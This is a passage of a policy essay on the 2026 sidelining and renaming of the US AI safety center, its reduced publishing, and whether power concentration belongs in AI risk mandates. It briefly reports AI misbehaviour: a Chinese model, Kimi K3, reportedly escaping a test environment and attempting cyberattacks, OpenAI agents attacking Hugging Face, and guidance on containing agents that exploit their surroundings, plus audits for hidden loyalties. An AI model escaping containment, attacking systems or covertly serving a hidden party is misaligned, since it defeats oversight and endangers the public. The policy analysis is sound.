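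A week later, the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The center was still testing models internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve the center's power. Cybersecurity was the first example on Lutnick's 2025 list of risks for the center to test, but the center now had less control over it than over any other subject.

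Ted Budd, a Republican senator, was among the first to object. On 26 June he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also praised the center for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) asked him four sets of questions, to answer by 1 September:

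- What were the specific justifications for removing Burns and Fall, for taking down the documents on the center's testing agreements, and for blocking its reports? Khanna was relying on press reports for all of this, and the evidence that anybody pushed Fall out is weaker than for Burns.
- How did the department respond to the security weaknesses of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had reportedly escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, and how would it prevent similar incidents?
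- How would it measure and reduce the risks of advanced Chinese open models while the center had no permanent director?
- Would the center keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

In the last question, Khanna cited a report that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. The center had measured this for DeepSeek's models in 2025, as Trump's AI Action Plan required. The plan told the center to publish such findings only "as appropriate", so officials could stop publishing them without formally defying it. Khanna, a Democrat, presented the omission as a danger to national security, and so asked for more work on misinformation in the same terms that Republicans used to defend the center's security testing.

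The Journal had reported that the halt would last while officials put the June order into effect. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that, according to Axios, the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework by early August but had not said what the framework contained or who had seen it. Five Democratic senators complained that the government was restricting access to models through a "black-box" process, and warned that customers who could not predict when an American model might become unavailable would turn to Chinese ones. If they were right, secrecy was hurting the adoption of American AI, which the center was supposed to promote. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework was still secret in October.

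### What the center still published

The center continued to publish some research after the June instruction, so the Associated Press overstated when it reported on 8 November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". The center released an assessment of GLM-5.2, which appeared on 16 June. In July it published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Both assessments concern Chinese models, which the administration had reason to criticise in public. Officials may have allowed exceptions for them, though nobody has described such a rule.

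On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The center developed the guidance with the two security agencies, according to ExecutiveGov. It advises developers to give agents as little access as possible, to be able to shut them down quickly, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. It also advises developers to confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and to notify the government.

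The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and thereby breaks the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if an attacker tricked the agent, its actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition. The guidance is therefore about loss of control, which matters for the center's mandate because Lutnick had left that subject off his list in 2025. The center worked on the guidance with security agencies that might have been expected to care only about attackers. That year's agent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had made the subject hard to avoid.

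Later in October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the center. The questions involve procedures that may produce either useful or harmful materials. About 30 frontier models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such pattern.

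The government chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale ran the models and released the results. The partnership dates from February 2025, before the center's first change of name, so it is also weak evidence of what the center could start in 2026. DualChem does show that officials did not treat every dangerous subject as too sensitive for publication. Between June and November, the center continued to issue guidance and help build tests, but the government's own accounts of how particular models performed became scarce. Outsiders need those accounts to judge whether a company's safety claims are true.

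### Closer to the White House, under a new name

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's dismissal. This fits poorly with the Journal's account of officials who resented Cairncross's influence, and a Commerce official had a reason to present the department's loss of authority as the secretary's own idea.

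In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) does not name the office, so this may be the same plan at a later stage. Informal reporting is harder for Congress to oversee than a formal transfer, because the center still officially belongs to the Commerce Department.

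Trump had meanwhile chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate the government's work on AI. That autumn, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. In August, Khanna had written to Lutnick instead.

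The center changed its name a second time between Khanna's letter and mid-October, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matches the wording of an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents that are not laws. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything, but under the order the term covers every AI system.

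The second renaming did not change the center's tasks. On NIST's website, for example, the center's duty to ensure American dominance of international AI standards was reworded to refer to "SI standards". The change in terminology reached the whole executive branch, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. Lutnick had justified the first renaming with an argument about censorship and innovation, while the second followed the president's preferred vocabulary. The new term leaves officials without a plain way to distinguish today's systems from much more powerful ones. The House bill to establish the center would restore "AI" to its name.

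### Muted findings or more influence

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The White House did stop some reports, which is good evidence of muting, but no one has reported that an official changed a result. The industry's role is less clear than these critics suggest. In June OpenAI wanted a stronger center, while Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted security to count for more in the testing of models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, feared that overzealous testing would slow down releases. Officials who wanted stricter control thus had as much to do with the muting as anyone trying to protect the companies.

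Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, warned that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for "executive discretion and secrecy", and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The center had already lost its work on fairness, and the public could now see less of the security work that had replaced it.

Others told the Associated Press that a place near the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. The argument is reasonable, since Trump's attention matters a good deal in his administration and the British institute gained influence when the prime minister took up its findings. By November, though, the center had gained little from about six months of shared management. Its budget was unchanged, and the White House had left it out of Gold Eagle, a programme for reporting software vulnerabilities,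 although the Commerce Department was taking part.

The center also had little influence on the year's largest decisions. In June the government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the center as peripheral to these decisions and attributes the Anthropic ban to a contest among people with access to the president. Moving three of the center's senior staff into the White House could give the center more influence, but it could also leave the remaining scientists without leaders of their own, under an acting head who also runs all of NIST.

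### Partisan attack and executive direction

Ted Cruz had attacked the old institute over fairness and misinformation, and he wanted it to do less or to have no basis in law. Cairncross intervened in 2026 for nearly the opposite reason. Officials considered tests of cyber capability important enough to place under security agencies, and they wanted a say over who learned the results. Dropping fairness could help the center against attacks like Cruz's, but not against Cairncross's intervention, which concerned the work the center had kept.

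A narrow security remit may make this kind of control more likely. Officials can justify secrecy on security grounds, since publishing how well a model can attack power grids could help attackers. Security work also brings in agencies such as the NSA, which are larger than the center and used to classified work. A body that works almost entirely on such subjects has little else to publish when those agencies take over. The British institute's studies of persuasion and emotional reliance would be hard to classify on security grounds. An American center doing similar research might have continued to publish through the summer of 2026, although under Trump any work on misinformation could also have drawn a partisan attack.

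The strategists' best reply is that a wider mandate would not have stopped the White House from taking control of cyber testing. Biden's institute also tested for cyberattacks, and he had already directed its findings to his national security adviser. Once Anthropic's Mythos could carry out serious cyberattacks, any president would have wanted to see the results before the public did. This is convincing about cyber results, but it doesn't explain why the center stopped reporting on Chinese propaganda, since those reports don't help attackers.

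Britain's example is another reason to doubt that a security remit must lead to silence. Its institute covers most of the same dangers and keeps some results private, but it kept publishing through 2026, and Burnham asked it to release a letter warning about loss of control. The subject matter alone therefore does not explain the American officials' choices.

Rivalry between officials is one possible explanation for the political control of the center. The Journal's sources described Cairncross and his allies as seeking more say over evaluations, and a small office with no permanent head is easy to push aside. Hostility to Anthropic probably explains Burns's removal better than any theory about mandates. The administration has also tightened its hold on other sources of independent judgement. Some intelligence analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House for fear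 of retaliation, according to two former officials and a current one cited in *'Little lily pads'* in The Straits Times. The article also describes a turf war between the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence. Because these examples all involve security bodies, they don't show whether the administration wants control in general or whether the control comes from working on security. But Trump's instruction that NIST delete references to misinformation and diversity from its risk framework shows that he also directed work with no security purpose.

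The Pentagon's weapons-testing office offers the closest parallel. It checks whether new weapons work and are safe, and the law requires it to post its annual reports to Congress online, a duty the AI center has never had. In 2026 it nevertheless removed the reports from public view, including some that had been available for years, and readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. Critics doubted this because the office had already lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

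## Whether the lesson carries over to power concentration

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risks want to add power concentration to the usual list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes several ways it could happen. A company or country with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined. Its leaders might use their better AI to lobby or manipulate lawmakers. Once machines did most of the work and the fighting, ordinary people could no longer resist by striking or rebelling. The profile calls the economic routes "quite speculative", and 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the risk as of September 2025.

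The dilution objection is that adding this risk would cost support for work on the others. Applied to the two institutes, the argument has four steps:

1. Opponents attacked the American institute because its supporters had a wide list of risks.
2. Both governments shortened their lists, and both institutes survived.
3. Power concentration would make the list longer again.
4. Adding it would therefore revive the attacks and lose the support that a shorter list had won.

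Several writers defend parts of this argument, but the connection with the institutes is mostly implicit. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that misuse and loss of control are too complicated to attract a mass movement, so organisers would have to recruit people who care about jobs, inequality or the environment. Those causes are easier to explain, and he expects them to take over the movement. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth but also posts constantly about zoning reform, which would lead people to doubt the warning. Neither essay mentions the renamed institutes.

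The asteroid essay supports the objection less clearly than its title suggests. It argues that campaigners should drop "hobby politics", such as opinions on housing or the Middle East, but keep whatever their central aims require. One of those aims is to keep humanity from being "fully disempowered". It is unclear whether this covers a world in which a few people control everything through AI, since humans would still be in charge but almost nobody would have a say. The essay also counts licensing and control of computing power as core policies. Both give officials new power over developers, so anyone who designs them has to consider who will hold that power.

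### Breadth or partisanship

The claim that a broad mandate provoked the attacks fits the American case poorly. Republicans had objected to particular subjects and to regulation, and they did not complain when Lutnick gave the center more tasks than it had before.

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, written days after Kyle's Munich speech, explains the hostility in a similar way. By 2025, he argued, politicians already saw AI safety as a kind of Biden-era technology regulation. A Republican who heard the case for it would ask whether Democrats had wanted the same thing the year before. Yet few Democrats defended it, so it was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" without gaining a party's protection. If he is right, a subject's associations matter more than the number of subjects. He also doubted that a new name would help, since politicians would soon notice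 the same people making the same requests.

Britain provides a better test, because Kyle kept loss of control on the list while dropping bias. Loss of control is the more speculative of the two, so a minister who wanted to keep only proven dangers would have dropped it first. Bias had become partisan, at least in the United States, whereas loss of control has attracted interest from both American parties. According to *Best practices already exist*, 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026, though that does not mean they would vote to fund work on it.

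The table compares eight risks by who would cause them, whom they threaten, and their status in the two mandates before and after the 2025 changes.

| Risk | Who causes it | Whom it threatens | British mandate | American mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Terrorists, hostile states | The public | Listed before and after | Listed before and after |
| Cyberattack | Criminals, hostile states | Governments, companies, the public | Listed before and after | Listed before and after |
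| Crime | Fraudsters, abusers, other criminals | Individuals and companies | Cybercrime listed before; fraud and child sexual abuse added | Fraud named in Biden's order, but not as a task for the institute; absent after |
| Loss of control | An AI system, after errors by its developer or operator | Everyone | Listed before and after | In Biden's definition of dangerous models; absent from Lutnick's list |
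| Bias | Developers, employers, public bodies | Groups that a system treats worse | Listed before; excluded after | Fairness among the consortium's skills before; removed after |
| Persuasion and misinformation | Hostile states, campaigners, developers | Voters and users | Listed before; still studied after, though absent from Kyle's letter | Disinformation named in Biden's order; only foreign influence after |
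| Freedom of speech | Governments and companies that restrict it | Speakers and their audiences | Not listed before; excluded after | Not listed before; "censorship" a reason for the change, and a subject of tests on Chinese models |
| Power concentration | Heads of government, officials, leaders of AI companies | Everyone else, including parliaments and courts | In a minister's foreword before, without tests; absent after | Market dominance named in Biden's order, but not as a task for the institute; absent after |

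Neither government ever told its institute to study power concentration, so neither could drop the subject. Kyle's letter to Parliament and Lutnick's statement did not mention it, and the documented attacks on the American institute did not concern it. The episodes therefore bear on the objection only by analogy, and the conclusion depends on whether power concentration is more like bias or more like loss of control.

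Concern about power concentration resembles concern about bias when campaigners direct it at rich companies. Ted Cruz had already treated concern about inequality as left-wing, and he would probably see talk of billionaires the same way. But like loss of control, power concentration is severe, hard to reverse and unpopular with voters of every party, and few politicians would publicly support rule by a handful of people.

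People who fear a deliberate seizure of power also disagree about who would attempt it. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* says that some worry mostly about the head of an AI company, and others about a head of state. A Republican who distrusts Silicon Valley and a Democrat who distrusts Trump could therefore both support work on power concentration. But both concerns are about powerful people. A president of either party is unlikely to welcome research into how a president might use AI to escape the control of Congress. The most likely opponents are the people in office, so an institute that studied the subject could lose its government's support even if neither party's voters minded.

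The asteroid essay gives another reason for caution. The message about climate change should have appealed to everyone, but carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened certain industries, which spent decades presenting the subject as a left-wing cause. The remedies for power concentration also threaten particular interests. 80,000 Hours suggests contracts that stop any one actor from gaining too much influence over AI, wide access to the best models where this is safe, and stronger whistleblower protection. A company that stood to lose from these measures could give the subject a partisan reputation it does not yet have.

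The same profile calls power concentration "a spicy topic" and warns that work on it could backfire, because publicity could give ambitious people ideas or persuade them to seize power before a rival does. It recommends less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now without working on it directly. This objection is more specific than the one about dilution, and someone could accept it and still think that a longer list of risks does no harm in itself.

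### A broad coalition against a bill for the center

The best recent example of the drawbacks of breadth comes from the alliance around AI safety, and it affected the American center. *The Flood*, Leicht's 2026 essay on political spending, describes what happened when Trahan and Obernolte published the draft of their broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft proposed more money for the center and a federal version of the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI, in exchange for overriding many other state laws.

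Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had praised the administration for keeping the center, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements left out the safety provisions and linked the override of state laws to murders and school shootings. He says the groups rejected the draft because they expected a better offer later and because they had formed an alliance in 2025 to defeat an earlier proposal to block state AI laws. The alliance included child safety groups, trade unions and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in return for rules on frontier models.

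This is a real drawback, because groups that wanted a stronger center campaigned against a bill that would have provided one. However, Leicht himself thought the bill would probably have failed anyway, and the groups could also have objected on safety grounds alone, since the state laws are strong. The opposition to the 2025 proposal was also broad, and although that breadth later made it harder to agree on a law, it helped to defeat the proposal. In his essay on movements, Leicht credits genuine public support for AI regulation, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, with persuading 99 senators to strike the proposal down.

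The episode is also more about allies than risks. A safety group can add power concentration to its own list without promising anything to a trade union. The problem arises if the new subject brings in partners with firm demands of their own, such as campaigners who want governments to break up large technology companies. Leicht's *The Flood* proposes having more organisations, so that a politician of any persuasion can find one whose case fits. In the index of his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, the summary of a February 2025 essay makes the similar point that a more varied set of institutions "could take more chances and be less strategically vulnerable". On this view, one group could work on power concentration while another talked to Republicans about bioweapons, and neither would have to answer for the other.

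### What the framing experiments measured

The objection assumes that concern about one risk reduces concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related assumption, that talk of human extinction makes people care less about harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

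The headlines about existential risk raised people's concern about it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was no longer significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

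In the second experiment, by contrast, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that readers should assume such claims of distraction are false unless somebody shows otherwise, but the study doesn't justify that assumption for power concentration. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether catastrophic risks crowd out present harms, while the dilution objection concerns whether adding a new catastrophic risk weakens support for the existing ones. None of their three sets of headlines was about power concentration. People can also worry about several things at once without worrying less about any of them, whereas a minister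 has to divide a budget. Similarly, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the study as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, which forced people to choose between messages. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk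 last.

Inequality was the theme nearest to power concentration, and it appealed most to people aged 25 to 34. This is weak evidence that a message about power concentration would not be popular, but inequality is about who has money, and a message about unaccountable rulers might do better or worse. The survey also did not test dilution, because it measured which message people preferred and not whether hearing two together weakens either. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they had an interest in finding messages that work, though not obviously in favouring particular ones.

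Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment, showing one group a case for government testing of AI that mentions weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and another group the same case with power concentration added. They could then compare the two groups' support for funding that testing within each party. Politicians and their staff would be harder to recruit than online volunteers, but their answers would matter more.

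### Why ministers and the public chose differently

Kyle said that the British list of 2025 followed public expectations, but it does not match what these surveys found. Participants in the 2024 experiments worried more about present harms, including bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe. The surveys included no question about what a government institute should study, so they neither refute nor support his claim.

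One reason is that few people base their votes on the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions largely decide issues that matter little to voters. They cite an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Leicht made the same point about safety rules, which people support in polls but do not prioritize. If a few powerful people strongly object to a subject that most people care about somewhat, a minister can therefore drop it without consequence. Cruz, for example, could block a bill or demand documents, unlike someone worried about a biased hiring tool.

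Even the polls on loss of control conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues write that about 60% of people are concerned about it and that the figure has held steady. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a fall from 67% to 36% in two years, citing research by the same foundation. The questions probably differed. The second article also notes that ControlAI, with a team of three, used a message about extinction to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back safety measures publicly. The message that does worst with the general public has worked well with legislators, on whom an institute depends more directly.

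Campaigners who want public pressure reach the opposite conclusion from Leicht. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race that drew at most a couple of hundred people, at a time when voters rated AI worse than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. In the article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres bring people to protests, but are "symptoms" of a group of unaccountable billionaires and executives concentrating power in their companies. In his account, power concentration connects these everyday complaints to loss of control, so including it would gain support, whereas the dilution objection predicts it would lose support.

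Leicht replies in the same article that a movement about everything would end up dropping existential risk from whatever law it won. Both men could be right, because McCoy wants crowds and votes, while Leicht wants officials to trust experts. The institutes' audience is officials, so evidence from protests tells us little about whether a longer list of issues would hurt them. McCoy's message would also reinforce the doubts of a Republican who suspects that AI safety is a cover for attacks on business.

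### Who could study it

Even if a government institute could study power concentration without losing support, it might be the wrong body to do so. Governments have a motive to leave out risks that they or their suppliers could be responsible for, and those responsible here could include the prime minister or president, senior officials, and the companies whose models the institutes test. By late 2026 both institutes were also being drawn closer to their heads of government, and their staff would find it hard to publish a warning that their own leader was using AI to escape scrutiny. The British directors' letter of November 2026 was frank, but it was about AI companies' systems, and Burnham had asked for it to be published.

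The difficulty is smaller when the threat comes from a company. 80,000 Hours recommends auditing models for "secret loyalties", meaning that somebody has trained a model to covertly serve a person or company. A government that runs its services on such a model would be among the victims, so ministers have a good reason to pay for the audits. The U.S. Department of Commerce assigned the American center to search for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Checking American models for hidden loyalties to their makers would need similar skills, although the makers would have to agree to the tests.

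When the danger is the government itself, the work belongs with courts, universities, journalists and auditors who report to the legislature, because they have less to fear from a minister. Much of what the profile recommends here needs laws and contracts more than laboratory tests. For example, it recommends that governments be open about how they use AI, and that Congress and auditors have access to the strongest models when wider release would be unsafe. But outside bodies rarely see a model before release. A legal duty to publish does not guarantee independence either, as the Pentagon showed when it removed its weapons-testing reports from public view.

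So the selection argument favours dividing the subject rather than keeping power concentration off official lists altogether. The institutes would take hidden loyalties and similar technical questions under their security mandates, and bodies that ministers do not control would take abuses by governments. The technical part might not need a new heading, because the American center's instructions already include "covert, malicious behavior". Doing without one would avoid most of the political damage that the dilution objection predicts, but it would leave the public with no official statement that the risk exists.

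The institutes can also make power concentration worse. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The White House's control over new models in 2026 was a step in that direction, even if officials had plausible security reasons. If an institute has early access to every strong model and reports only to the head of government, that person gains knowledge that the legislature lacks. Lawmakers who write an institute's mandate therefore have to decide who else sees its results, even if they don't ask it to study power concentration.
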